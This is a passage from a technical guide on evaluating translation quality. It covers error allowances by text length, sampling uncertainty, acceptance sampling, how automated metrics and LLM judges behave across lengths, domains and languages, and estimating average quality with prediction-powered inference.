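A buyer can work out how many errors to allow in texts of different lengths from decisions its experts have already made. Lommel and colleagues describe an organisation whose evaluators had for some time marked errors and separately decided whether each translation was acceptable. Some translations with two or three errors had failed and others with twenty had passed. The organisation calculated the average number of errors at which translations became unacceptable, tried several sets of error weights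 to find the one that best matched the evaluators' decisions, and then tested it on live work. Doing this separately for texts of about 300, 1,000 and 3,000 words would show whether the number of errors experts accept grows more slowly than the length of the text, without relying on a formula from psychology.

### What readers tolerate and how often translators err

Even if the survey answers are right and readers do lose patience with long texts, that is not enough reason for a buyer to use the curve to judge translators. A translator who makes 4 minor errors per 1,000 words makes about 12 in 3,000 words without being any worse at the job. Under the curve, this translator can pass three 1,000-word texts with 4 errors each but fail if the buyer checks them as one 3,000-word text, because 12 errors exceed the limit of 8.4.

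The effect on pass rates is large. If errors fall at random, their number in a sample follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The table compares this translator with one who makes twice as many errors, when the allowance at 1,000 words is 5 points:

| Words checked | 4 errors per 1,000, proportional rule | 4 errors per 1,000, curve | 8 errors per 1,000, proportional rule | 8 errors per 1,000, curve |
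|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 74% | 92% | 41% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 79% | 19% | 19% |
| 3,000 | 84% | 16% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Under the proportional rule, checking more text makes the verdict more reliable, as it should, because the better translator passes more often and the worse one less often. Under the curve, the better translator's pass rate falls from 79% to 16% as the sample grows, even though that translator's error rate is below what the buyer allows at 1,000 words. A company that uses the curve to rank its suppliers would penalise those whose work it checks most thoroughly.

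The curve has a similar problem when a buyer checks only part of a text. Its x is the number of words the evaluator checked, but a reader's tolerance depends on how many words the reader reads. Suppose an evaluator checks 1,000 words of a 10,000-word manual and finds 5 points, which is a pass. At that rate the whole manual contains about 50 points, four times the 12.5 that the curve would allow if the evaluator had read all of it. To apply readers' tolerance consistently, the evaluator would calculate the allowance for the whole manual, 1.25 points per 1,000 words, and compare the sample's error rate with that. A 1,000-word sample could then contain only one minor error.

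The right rule depends on the decision. A publisher that has had experts check an entire text, and wants to know whether readers will tolerate it, has reason to allow fewer errors per word in a long text. It should base that allowance on decisions about texts of the same length. A company that wants to know how good a translator or translation engine is should measure errors per 1,000 words, whatever the text's length, and state how uncertain the measurement is.

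### How much text a verdict needs

The uncertainty is larger than most people expect. Gladkoff, Sorokina and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Translation Quality Evaluation (TQE)*, calculated it for a very good translation with 0.07 errors per sentence, or about one per page. They treated every sentence as either containing an error or not. With p for the share of sentences that contain one and n for the number of sentences checked, the margin of a 95% interval is

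Δ = 1.96 √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Text checked | Error rate per sentence |
|---|---|
| 1 sentence | 0.07 ± 0.5 |
| 1 page (15 sentences) | 0.07 ± 0.12 |
| 10 pages | 0.07 ± 0.04 |
| 42 pages (625 sentences, about 10,000 words) | 0.07 ± 0.02 |
| 166 pages (2,500 sentences, about 42,000 words) | 0.07 ± 0.01 |

A one-page sample is consistent with both a flawless translation and one that has nearly three errors per page. Halving the margin of error requires four times as much text.

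A buyer rarely checks 42 pages. In a more typical example from the same paper, a reviewer checks 400 words of a 1,000-word job and finds 2 minor errors. That is 5 errors per 1,000 words, the same as the allowance in the examples above. The sample covers a good part of the job, which narrows the margin, but the interval still runs from 0 to about 10 errors per 1,000 words. The lower end can't be right, because the reviewer found two errors. Gladkoff and colleagues point out in their later paper that the formula is a poor approximation when errors are few.

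An exact calculation for Poisson counts avoids this problem. The next table assumes that a small part of a much larger body of work shows exactly 4 minor errors per 1,000 words, and gives the range of true rates that are consistent with it:

| Words checked | Errors found | 95% interval, errors per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 | 0.1 to 22.3 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 |
| 3,000 | 12 | 2.1 to 7.0 |
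| 10,000 | 40 | 2.9 to 5.4 |

The interval for 250 words is so wide that a score would mean almost nothing, which supports the advice not to score shorter samples. Even at 1,000 words, the usual reference length, a score can't distinguish a translator who is well within an allowance of 5 from one who makes twice as many errors as it permits. Lommel and colleagues write that uncertainty no longer does significant harm above roughly 300 words, but they also cite the 2022 calculations as showing that a stable rating needs more than 3,400 words and that even 2,000 leave considerable uncertainty. The 3,400-word figure is the better one to use for planning.

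Both calculations are optimistic because they assume that errors occur independently and evenly throughout the text, which Lommel and colleagues say is untrue of translations. A misunderstood term can cause an error on every page where it occurs, and a translator may rush the last chapter. Spreading the sample over the whole text helps, because when errors cluster, a single continuous passage can easily contain far fewer or far more of them than the rest of the text.

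Chance explains some of the complaints about short samples. Under the proportional rule, a translator who makes 4 errors per 1,000 words fails 26% of one-page samples, because a page sometimes has two or more errors. Evaluators who know the translator's work would find the rule too harsh, even if their tolerance were proportional to length. The curve reduces these unfair failures to 8%, but it also passes 68% of pages by a translator who makes twice as many errors. No allowance can make both rates low, because one page contains too little information to distinguish the two translators reliably.

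The American Translators Association certifies translators on passages of about 250 words, and Lommel and colleagues regard this as the shortest credible test. Every candidate translates two passages, and two reviewers mark each one. Having a second reviewer reduces the risk that one person misses an error or marks too harshly, but only a second passage reduces the risk that the candidate happened to get a text that suited them.

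### Acceptance sampling

For short samples, the MQM Council recommends statistical quality control, a set of methods that factories use to decide whether to accept a large batch of goods after inspecting a few. The part relevant to translation buyers is acceptance sampling, for which the ISO 2859 standards contain tables of ready-made plans. In an announcement on Slator, a translation industry news site, the Council explains that the method gives the probabilities of two mistakes rather than a quality rating. The producer's risk is the chance that the buyer rejects good work, and the consumer's risk is the chance that the buyer accepts bad work.

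The Council's papers don't work out a plan for translation, but the principle is simple. The buyer decides what counts as good work and what counts as bad work, say 4 and 8 minor errors per 1,000 words, and then looks at the risks of each possible rule. For a single page they are:

| Errors allowed on one page | Good work rejected | Bad work accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 14% |
| 1 | 26% | 41% |
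| 2 | 8% | 68% |

These risks are too high for most purposes, but the buyer can at least see them, unlike with a score of 96 for the same page. A buyer that wants to reject good work at most 5% of the time and accept bad work at most 10% of the time needs a sample of about 3,100 words, and should accept the work if the sample contains no more than 18 minor errors. If the buyer counts work as bad only when it reaches 20 errors per 1,000 words, a much smaller sample is enough, because very bad work is easy to recognise.

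The 18 errors allowed in this plan equal 5.8 per 1,000 words, which is between the rates the buyer calls good and bad. The curve would allow about 8.5 errors in the same sample, so it would reject most of the work the buyer considers good. Acceptance sampling gives longer samples an allowance closer to the proportional one, and the extra text leads to fewer wrong decisions to accept or reject work.

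A buyer can also combine evidence from several jobs. Ten one-page jobs from the same translator total 2,500 words, which give much better evidence of the translator's quality than any single job. If the client needs a verdict on a single one-page job, the simplest solution is to check the whole page. This removes sampling error, so the remaining uncertainty comes from the reviewer.

### What follows for scores of single sentences

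Automated systems score most translations one sentence or short passage at a time, far below every length limit in this section. Some software applies the MQM formulas at that level. For example, the translation program translate5 can use an automated check to find the errors in a segment, and then calculates a raw MQM score for the segment that cannot go below zero.

In a 17-word sentence, one minor error gives a raw score of 94.1 and one major error gives 70.6, so both would fail the legal buyer's pass mark of 99.5. An allowance of 5 penalty points per 1,000 words gives the sentence only 0.085 points, less than the 0.1 that some MQM versions deduct for a misplaced comma. The logarithmic curve allows 0.18 points, which is enough for the comma but no other error. In practice, a pass mark in penalty points therefore rejects every single sentence with a marked error, and its accuracy depends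 entirely on whether the program marks errors correctly.

Lommel and colleagues go further and argue that automatic scoring of sentences "makes no sense, regardless of the method used". Their main reasons are that trained linguists often disagree about a single sentence, since language is ambiguous and much depends on context, and that a score from such a small sample is statistically uncertain. They also argue that language models cannot reason and so cannot annotate errors reliably, but later results, such as those on major errors in the Apple comparison, have made this argument outdated.

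The statistical reason applies only if the sentence is a sample of something larger. An error-free 17-word sentence is consistent with any rate from zero to over 200 errors per 1,000 words, so it can't be used to judge the translator or the engine. But an agency deciding whether to deliver that particular sentence has the whole text it wants to judge, so there is no sampling error. Disagreement among linguists remains a serious objection in both cases, as the Apple experts' split over error-free passages shows.

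Lommel and colleagues are right that a score for a single sentence is a poor quality rating, but it can still be useful for sorting, as it was in Metzger's review of translations from Pali. A company that wants to publish a quality rating should rate many sentences together.

Even if a program accepts every sentence in a document, some of them may still be bad, and the risk grows with the document's length. In the earlier example of an agency with a pass mark of 70, experts would have rejected 3.6% of the segments that the program accepted. A document of 1,000 words has about 59 sentences. If the program accepts all of them and the mistakes are independent, the document contains about two bad sentences on average and has about a 12% chance of containing none. For 5,000 words, the average is more than ten. An agency that promises clean documents needs a stricter pass mark for sentences in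 long documents, or a separate check of the whole text.

Giving a program the whole document at once introduces a different problem, because its scores may change with length. *Penalizing Length* (2025) defines the length bias of a quality estimation program as

bias at length l = average score for texts of length l − their true quality

and finds that it becomes more and more negative as translations get longer. A long translation gets a lower score than a short one of equal quality, so a pass mark that an agency set on single sentences would reject too many paragraphs.

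LLM judges that mark errors can go wrong in the opposite direction. Domhan and Zhu (2025), in *Same evaluation, more tokens*, found that they mark fewer errors in longer texts and rank translation systems less accurately. Suppose a 3,000-word translation has 24 minor errors, and a judge marks 18 of them when it reads one page at a time but only 12 when it reads everything at once. With a proportional allowance of 15, the translation fails the first time and passes the second. The logarithmic curve, with its allowance of 8.4, would reject it both times, but the judge would still miss more errors when reading the whole text. Domhan and Zhu largely removed the effect in two ways, by fine-tuning the model and by using "Focus Sentence Prompting", which, as its name suggests, directs the model to one sentence at a time.

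A checker can test for both problems with texts that experts have already judged. If the checker joins ten sentences of equal quality from one document, the score of the joined text should be close to the average of the ten separate scores. To see whether an LLM judge overlooks more errors in longer texts, the checker can compare the number it marks in the joined text with the total it marks in the separate sentences. If the results change with length, the agency should either score all texts in pieces of the same size or set a separate pass mark for each band of lengths, using experts' decisions on texts from that band.

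## Checking the score again for a new domain or language

An agency that set its pass mark on news articles will eventually receive a patient leaflet or a text in a new language. The program will still return plausible scores between 0 and 100, but they may no longer follow expert judgement, or the same score may correspond to a different level of quality. The agency can find out only by collecting new expert ratings.

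### What a trained metric gets from its ratings

COMET's embeddings come from XLM-RoBERTa, a general language model, and a small network converts them into a score. The network starts with random values, and the developers train it to match human ratings as closely as possible. Zouhar, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuned Machine Translation Metrics Struggle in Unseen Domains*, retrained COMET from the start to see how much the ratings contribute. On WMT texts, Kendall's τ between COMET's scores and the experts' was 0.118 before any training on ratings and 0.324 after one pass through WMT's 0-to-100 ratings.

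Almost everything COMET can do depends on which texts and languages its training ratings cover, and on who gave those ratings. The texts were mainly news and Wikipedia articles. WMT reuses many kinds of text from year to year, so a trained metric may do well in its contests partly because the material is familiar. The MQM ratings that Zouhar and colleagues had for training covered only English to German, English to Russian and Chinese to English.

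The raters also affect the scale. They differed so much in strictness that training on their raw MQM scores was unstable, so the researchers had to standardise each annotator's scores first. A metric trained this way estimates how far a translation lies above or below the average of what WMT's annotators were rating at the time, and that average does not show whether a hospital would accept the text.

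The boundaries between domains are not obvious. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami (2026), in *Toward Domain-Specific Machine Translation and Quality Estimation Systems*, distinguishes definitions by topic, genre and origin, and prefers origin because a label such as "medical" can cover both clinical reports and public health advice. Origin is also the safest definition for an agency, which can treat each client's documents as a separate domain until a check shows that two of them behave alike. He adds that quality estimation is more vulnerable to a change of domain than translation is, because expert ratings are much scarcer than translated sentences.

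### The biomedical study

Zouhar and colleagues ran the first large test of trained metrics outside WMT's usual texts. They took biomedical abstracts that 21 entrants in a 2021 WMT contest had translated, and asked 46 linguists, all experienced with such texts, to mark the errors under MQM. This produced about 25,000 segment ratings in 11 language directions. The published abstracts were unreliable as references because non-native speakers or machines may have written some of them, so professionals translated the texts again and other linguists checked the new translations.

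Comparing a metric's agreement with experts on news and on medical abstracts can mislead. BLEU's τ with the experts was 0.134 on the WMT texts and 0.213 on the biomedical ones. BLEU has no settings fitted to either domain, so the higher figure can hardly mean that it had become a better metric. The test data differed, as 72% of the biomedical segments had no errors, compared with 45% of the WMT segments, and the biomedical segments with errors lost nearly twice as many points as the WMT ones.

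The spread of quality alone can have a large effect. Suppose a program's score equals the text's true quality plus a random error. With s_q for the standard deviation of the texts' quality and s_e for that of the program's errors, the correlation between score and quality is

r = s_q / √(s_q² + s_e²)

A program whose errors are typically 10 points gets an r of 0.93 on texts whose quality varies by 25 points and 0.45 on texts whose quality varies by 5, even though it is equally accurate on both.

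Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured each metric's lead over a baseline, the average τ of BLEU, chrF and TER (which counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference). They assumed that these three work equally well in every domain. The last two columns below are the differences from that average.

| Metric | τ, WMT texts | τ, biomedical | Lead, WMT texts | Lead, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
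| Average of BLEU, chrF and TER | 0.142 | 0.168 | – | – |
| BERTScore | 0.216 | 0.227 | 0.074 | 0.059 |
| PrismSrc | 0.121 | 0.267 | −0.021 | 0.099 |
| COMET-22 | 0.304 | 0.269 | 0.162 | 0.101 |
| COMET-21, fitted to MQM | 0.328 | 0.249 | 0.186 | 0.081 |
| BLEURT | 0.214 | 0.100 | 0.072 | −0.068 |
| GEMBA on a GPT-3.5 model | 0.280 | 0.159 | 0.138 | −0.009 |

The trained metrics (both versions of COMET, and BLEURT) lost much of their lead, while BERTScore and PrismSrc, which were not trained on WMT ratings, lost little or improved. GEMBA's drop is harder to interpret because OpenAI did not publish its model's training data.

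The baseline is open to challenge because BLEU, chrF and TER can't all be unaffected by the domain. From WMT to biomedical texts, τ rose by 0.079 for BLEU and 0.041 for chrF but fell by 0.040 for TER. COMET-22's lead over BLEU shrinks from 0.170 to 0.056, while its lead over TER goes from 0.164 to 0.169. BERTScore is probably a better baseline for this question, since it uses the same underlying language model as COMET but isn't trained on ratings. COMET-22's lead over BERTScore falls from 0.088 to 0.042, which supports the paper's conclusion. However, the WMT ratings cover three language directions and the biomedical ones eleven, so some of the change may come from the languages.

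In the retraining experiments, COMET's agreement with experts on biomedical texts stayed roughly level as it trained longer on WMT ratings, so longer training did not cause the loss. Training XLM-RoBERTa on more biomedical text improved BERTScore but not COMET. An agency therefore can't expect to fix a trained metric for a new domain with unrated text alone, even if it has plenty.

Adding biomedical ratings to COMET's training data did improve its scores on biomedical text. When Zouhar and colleagues added 1,000 in-domain judgements, its τ on the biomedical test texts rose from 0.287 to 0.313, and with 6,000 it reached 0.328. These results differ from the table because they are for the team's own retrained version. Nearly two thirds of the gain came from the first 1,000 judgements. Collecting 1,000 judgements takes about 14 hours at the 49 seconds each that Kocmi and colleagues measured for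 MQM, or about 105 hours at the pace of Popov's unhurried translators. The biomedical annotators earned $27.50 to $37.50 an hour, so 1,000 judgements would cost between about $400 and $4,000.

The study covers only one new domain and only single segments, not whole systems. COMET was still the best metric on the biomedical texts in absolute terms, with 0.284 for its best version, just ahead of PrismSrc. The study therefore doesn't show that anyone should go back to BLEU.

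### Software text, memes and informal language

Schmidt and colleagues later tried to isolate the effect of the domain, objecting that earlier studies had also varied the translation systems, the annotators or the evaluation conditions. They built a set of 18,800 error annotations, with several annotators, which is the source of the chemistry result quoted earlier. The annotators' errors were largely independent of one another, so averaging three experts' ratings cancels much of the noise. Averaging three metrics may leave a shared mistake in place, because the metrics tended to make the same errors.

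Much commercial translation is localisation, the adaptation of software, product lists and manuals for another market. Hämmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker (2026), in *LocQE*, tested CometKiwi on such text from clients of the translation company LILT. They had no expert ratings at scale, so they used a record of every machine translation that a human editor had changed. A good metric should score the edited version higher. CometKiwi did so only slightly more often than chance, and GEMBA running on GPT-4.1 did worse, although both had done well on WMT data.

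Some of the failures were mechanical. French typography calls for a non-breaking space before an exclamation mark, and editors care about it, but the software that splits text into tokens for CometKiwi discards such spaces, so the versions with and without the space both scored 84.83. In another example, the source sentence ended in a blank for the user to fill in. A German translation that kept the blank scored 78.89, while one that filled it with an invented word scored 84.20.

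Hämmerl and colleagues then trained CometKiwi further on 10,000 to 20,000 examples derived from edits, a set less than 1% the size of its original training data. Its accuracy at picking the edited version rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Training only on pairs of edited and unedited translations made the metric better at ranking two versions of a sentence, but it also squeezed nearly all the scores into a band about 0.04 wide and worsened the metric's agreement with experts across different sentences. Adding numerical scores, calculated from how much the editor had changed, kept the scale spread out. An agency that adapts a metric should expect its old pass mark to become meaningless.

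Several other tests suggest that automated scores favour literal translation. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers translation for 1,600 languages, found that automated scores matched human judgement in most of the cases its team inspected, but tended to be too high for literal renderings and unreliable on register and on meaning that depends on the paragraph. *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026) is an extreme case. Its translators worked on Russian memes, some with no help and some with an analysis of what the meme meant. A human judge ranked the unaided versions near the bottom, but three neural quality estimation metrics ranked them near the top, and the metrics' average correlation with the judge was near zero or negative. The metrics gave higher scores to translations that stayed close to the source, while the analysis was meant to help translators move away from it.

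Informal writing causes similar problems. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) tested LLM translations made with instructions about the audience and purpose. An LLM judge scored them higher than translations made without instructions, while xCOMET and chrF++ scored them lower. The judge and xCOMET disagreed in 21% to 50% of cases for conversation and social media, and in about 10% for how-to guides and similar web text. Disagreement alone doesn't show which is right, but the researchers found better, more informal translations that xCOMET had marked down. Some of the reference translations were also rather formal, so the judge was probably right in many of these cases.

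### Galen's Greek

The narrow-range problem appears clearly in a study of translated ancient medical texts. Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini translate 20 passages by the Greek physician Galen, each a little over 200 words long. Half came from *On Mixtures*, a theoretical work with two published English translations, and half from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. At least two specialists marked the errors in each of the 60 translations without knowing which model had produced it, then met and settled every difference. The raw MQM score was calculated from the agreed errors, with 25 points for a critical error.

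| | *On Mixtures* | Drug recipes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' average score | 95.2 | 79.9 | – |
| Standard deviation | 4.8 | 26.2 | – |
| Correlation of BERTScore with experts | −0.10 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Correlation of COMET with experts | −0.07 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Correlation of BLEU with experts | −0.08 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

None of the seven metrics correlated significantly with the experts' judgements on *On Mixtures*. BERTScore did not help distinguish one good translation from another, although the combined column alone would suggest that it measures the quality of translations from Greek well.

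The formula for the spread of quality accounts for much of the drop in correlation. A correlation of 0.85 on the recipes corresponds to errors of about 16 points, and with errors that large the formula predicts a correlation of only 0.28 on *On Mixtures*. The measured correlation is −0.10, but with 30 translations its 95% interval extends up to 0.27, close to the predicted value. BERTScore's errors may therefore be about the same size on both works.

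The high correlation for the recipes also depends on two passages full of minerals and plants, where all three models failed badly. Only BERTScore and COMET still had a significant rank correlation across the recipes (0.71 and 0.65), a measure less influenced by such extremes.

COMET ranked the two failed passages low, but its average score fell only from 77.3 on the other recipes to 72.5 on these two, while the experts' average fell by 56.7 points. One ChatGPT translation had 13 critical errors and an expert score of 0, but COMET gave it 73.3, so it would have passed a threshold of 70 set on modern text. BLEU erred in the other direction, giving 9.1 to a translation that the experts scored 95.7, because a good translation of Galen can share few phrases with a single reference.

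The share of rare words in the source text gave a better warning than most of the metrics. Zainaldin and colleagues counted a word as rare if it was absent from a 10-million-word collection of ancient Greek or occurred in it fewer than 50 times. More than 40% of the words were rare in the two failed passages, and no more than 24% in any other passage. Across the ten recipe passages, the share of rare words had a correlation of −0.97 with the experts' score, but without the two failed passages the correlation was −0.71, just short of significance. Still, the count takes very little effort and needs neither a translation nor a reference, so an agency can use it to decide which texts to send to a specialist before any program scores them.

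### The wrong kind of Arabic

A change of language can cause failures that a change of subject doesn't. One such failure led to the very high agreement between experts on Egyptian Arabic in the WMT 2025 data, mentioned earlier. The task asked for translations from English into Egyptian Arabic, but *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* estimates that about 60% were in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in writing across the Arab world. The estimate counts translations that an annotator gave a 0 and a single error mark, as the instructions required for text in the wrong language.

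The human annotators followed that instruction, and the alpha between them was above 0.90 in every domain. All four LLMs had the same instruction in their prompt but gave these translations high scores because the meaning was right. Their alpha with the experts was negative.

We can't learn much from either figure about how well anyone judged the Egyptian translations. In an invented example, two experts and an LLM score ten translations, six in Standard Arabic and four in Egyptian. Both experts give all six Standard Arabic translations a 0, while the LLM gives each of them a 90. The first expert scores the Egyptian translations 80, 70, 60 and 50, and the second scores them 60, 80, 50 and 70. The LLM gives these four the same scores as the first expert.

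| Krippendorff's alpha | All ten | The four in Egyptian Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 and Expert 2 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| Expert 1 and the LLM | −0.70 | 1.00 |

Over all ten, alpha mostly measures whether a rater applied the rule about the wrong variety. The remedy is to check the variety first and calculate agreement on quality only for the translations that pass. *Omnilingual MT* found that language identification software reliably caught output in the wrong language, but telling two varieties of Arabic apart is harder than telling French from Spanish, so the software needs its own check. A client may also accept Standard Arabic for a manual but reject it for an advertisement, so the agency has to settle which variety is acceptable before it collects any ratings.

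Other languages in the same data show that a result for one language may not hold for another. On English-to-Japanese translations, two of the LLMs agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other, in every domain. For Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal, the experts did much better than the LLMs. For Maasai, agreement was remarkably low between all raters, human or machine, so these ratings can't show whether an automated score for Maasai is good or bad.

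### Equal scores, unequal quality

Even when a program ranks translations correctly within each of two languages, a score of 80 in one may not mean the same as an 80 in the other. Ordinary ratings can't settle the question, because the translations differ in quality. *XQ-MEval* (2026) avoids this problem by constructing translations of equal quality. It started with 102 English sentences and their professional translations into nine languages, and used GPT-4o to insert major errors of four kinds: additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated words. Native speakers removed the errors that didn't work. Combining the rest produced translations with zero to five major errors, or 0 to 25 penalty points, in every language.

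The average scores for the nine languages were then compared at each number of errors. The table gives the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the nine averages as a percentage of their mean. It would be 0 if every language had the same average score.

| Metric | 1 error | 3 errors | 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (2022) | 2.4% | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| COMET-22 | 2.5% | 5.1% | 7.6% |
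| spBLEU | 1.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| chrF++ | 7.6% | 12.0% | 16.2% |
| xCOMET | 10.0% | 20.5% | 28.7% |
| MetricX-23 | 22.8% | 23.8% | 24.0% |

For most of the metrics, the gap between languages' scores widens as the translations get worse. Some of the filtering methods described earlier set each language's pass mark from the scores of good translations. This aligns the languages at the top of the scale but may not align them lower down, where the pass mark falls.

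The rows do not reliably rank the metrics, because the coefficient divides by the average score. A metric whose scores all lie between 0.75 and 0.85 will look consistent even if its scores for two languages differ by as much as three extra errors would lower a score.

Averaging such scores across languages can put two translation systems in the wrong order. Suppose a metric gives a German translation with one major error 0.80 and takes off 0.02 for each further error, but gives a Lao translation with one major error 0.60 and takes off 0.08 for each further error. Each further error then lowers the score four times as much in Lao as in German, so a system that makes more errors overall can have the higher average if fewer of them are in Lao.

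| | Errors, German | Errors, Lao | Average errors | Score, German | Score, Lao | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| System Y | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

System Y makes fewer errors but gets a lower average score. If flawless translations follow the same pattern, a single pass mark of 0.70 would accept a German translation with five major errors (0.72) and reject a perfect Lao one (0.68).

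The paper's remedy is to standardise scores within each language, using the mean and standard deviation for translations with zero to five errors. System X then averages 0.29 and System Y 0.59, which is the right order. Standardising can't erase a real difference in quality here, because the data was built with the same mixture of good and bad translations in every language. The gains on the paper's own data were modest. COMET-22's τ with the known error counts rose from 0.42 to 0.48 for single translations, and from 0.89 to 0.93 for artificial systems built from all nine languages.

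These translations are professional references with errors added, so they resemble real machine output only loosely. The four error types make up 46.3% of errors in existing MQM data and leave out grammar and style. The method also assumes that one major error is equally bad in Lao and in German. Still, it can show with little effort whether a program scores the same quality differently in two languages, and an agency could repeat it for its own pair with a few dozen sentences and one native speaker.

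### A procedure for a new domain

The easiest tests come before any expert starts rating. A program that can't score a correct translation above the same words in random order, or above a translation of some other sentence, isn't worth testing further. Passing proves little, however. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that every metric passed both tests, but that they had blind spots for wrong tenses, wrong official titles and words translated in their modern sense instead of the ancient one. A more useful test is to plant the errors that would matter most to the client, such as a changed dosage, a missing "not" or the wrong variety of the language, and see whether the score drops.

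The next step is to have two or three experts in the field rate a random sample of the new texts, translated by the engine the agency will use. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) found that with one annotator's marks, the leading metrics were so close that a different annotator could have changed their order, and that using several annotators largely solved the problem. Throwing out the texts on which the experts disagree, as *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) did for Indian languages, makes the ratings cleaner but also removes the hard texts, so the program will do better on the remaining texts than it will in use.

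The sample needs enough texts, and enough systems if the purpose is to compare systems. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) checked its metrics on 50 sentences and three systems, and warns that a rank correlation over three systems can take only a few values. A metric that ordered three systems at random would get a perfect correlation one time in six.

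After collecting the ratings, the checker compares the program with a second expert, leaving out one expert at a time, and with a simple baseline. If there are references that translators wrote from scratch, the baseline can be chrF. Without references, it can be an older quality estimation program, the length of the segment or the share of rare words. A trained metric that doesn't beat chrF on the agency's own texts is not worth using, however well it scored at WMT.

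The pass mark then needs its own check, which shows whether the program's scale has shifted or the program no longer ranks segments reliably. Suppose an agency's experts rate 300 segments from each of two new domains, contracts and patient leaflets, and reject 50 in each. The agency's old pass mark was 70, and 3.6% of the segments accepted at that mark were bad.

| Pass mark | Contracts accepted | Bad among them | Leaflets accepted | Bad among them |
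|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 270 | 28 (10%) | 270 | 45 (17%) |
| 80 | 210 | 8 (4%) | 210 | 34 (16%) |
| 90 | 100 | 2 (2%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

On contracts, the program still separates good segments from bad, and a pass mark of 80 restores roughly the old quality. The agency should confirm this on new texts, since 8 bad segments out of 210 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 7%. On leaflets, about one accepted segment in six is bad wherever the agency sets the pass mark. That is the same proportion as among all 300 segments, so the score doesn't help the agency choose which leaflet segments to accept.

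The agency can then try to adapt the program to leaflets. For a trained metric, about 1,000 expert ratings were enough to make a visible difference in the biomedical study. An agency whose translators already correct machine output can also train on those corrections at no extra cost. Some corrections only reflect an editor's taste, so the agency still needs expert ratings for the test, from documents not used in training. For an LLM judge, adding rated examples to the prompt did not improve agreement with the experts in the Apple study. Errors that follow a rule, such as altered numbers or missing spaces, are easier to catch with a few lines of ordinary code than by retraining. Hämmerl and colleagues taught CometKiwi such rules and raised its accuracy on them to nearly 90%, but it then became slightly worse at recognising editors' ordinary corrections.

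After any adaptation, the agency has to repeat the comparison and set a new pass mark. If the program still does no better than the baseline, the agency should stop using its score for leaflets and have translators read all of them, but it can keep using the program for contracts. The agency should check both domains again whenever the translation engine changes or the scoring program is updated, including unannounced updates by the supplier of an LLM judge.

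## Estimating average quality from many machine scores and a few expert ones

Besides a pass mark for individual texts, an agency often needs a figure for a whole batch, perhaps to tell a client how good last month's translations were or to choose between two translation engines. Suppose a program gives 10,000 translations an average score of 82. The agency wants to know what the average would be if experts had scored all 10,000.

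### A precise wrong answer

Scoring more texts makes a program's average score steadier but doesn't remove its bias. Suppose the experts' average would be 76, and the program's scores are 6 points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 20. As the program scores more texts, its average will tend to get closer to 82.

| Texts scored | Machine average | 95% interval | Contains 76? |
|---|---|---|---|
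| 25 | 82 | 74.2 to 89.8 | Yes |
| 100 | 82 | 78.1 to 85.9 | No |
| 10,000 | 82 | 81.6 to 82.4 | No |
| 1,000,000 | 82 | 81.96 to 82.04 | No |

Only the smallest sample gives an interval that includes the right answer, and only because the interval is so wide. The same problem occurs with real data. When Gao and colleagues used GEMBA scores alone to estimate the difference between two translation systems, the 95% intervals were very narrow and contained the true difference in human scores about 30% of the time.

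### The difference estimator

The remedy is to measure the bias and subtract it. Experts score a random sample of the 10,000 texts, and the agency calculates

estimate = machine average over all texts + average of (expert's score − machine's score) over the sample

Suppose the program's average score over all the texts is 82, and experts score 200 of them an average of 6 points lower than the program does. The estimated average quality is then 82 − 6 = 76. Any constant error in the program's scores changes both the 82 and the 6 by the same amount, so it cancels.

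If these 200 gaps have a standard deviation of 10, the margin of the 95% interval is

1.96 × √(20²/10,000 + 10²/200) = 1.96 × √(0.04 + 0.5) = 1.4

The experts' 200 scores alone, with a standard deviation of 20, would give a margin of error of 1.96 × 20/√200 = 2.8. Matching the smaller margin without the program would take about 740 expert scores. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 gaps between expert and program scores, so having the program score another million texts would hardly help.

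The same formula can be written as the experts' average on the sample, plus the program's average on all texts, minus the program's average on the sample. Suppose the 200 sampled texts average 75 from the experts and 81 from the program, and the program's average on all texts is 82. The sample was then probably slightly worse than the full set, so the formula raises the experts' 75 by one point.

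Survey statisticians call this method the difference estimator. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) brought it to machine-written text as "control variates" in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) extended it from averages to other quantities, such as quantiles and regression coefficients, in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. AI researchers now usually call it "prediction-powered inference" (PPI).

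### When the program adds little

The gain depends on how closely the program's scores follow the experts' from text to text. With s_e and s_m for the standard deviations of the experts' and the machine's scores, and r for the correlation between them, the variance of the gaps is

s_gap² = s_e² + s_m² − 2 × r × s_e × s_m

In the example, both standard deviations are 20 and r is 0.875, so the variance of the gaps is 100. If r were 0.5, the gaps would vary as much as the experts' scores and the program wouldn't help, and below 0.5 it would make the estimate worse.

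To prevent this, *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the machine scores by a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' average on the sample + λ × (machine average on all texts − machine average on the sample)

With n expert scores and N other texts that only the program has scored, the best weight is

λ = r × (s_e / s_m) / (1 + n/N)

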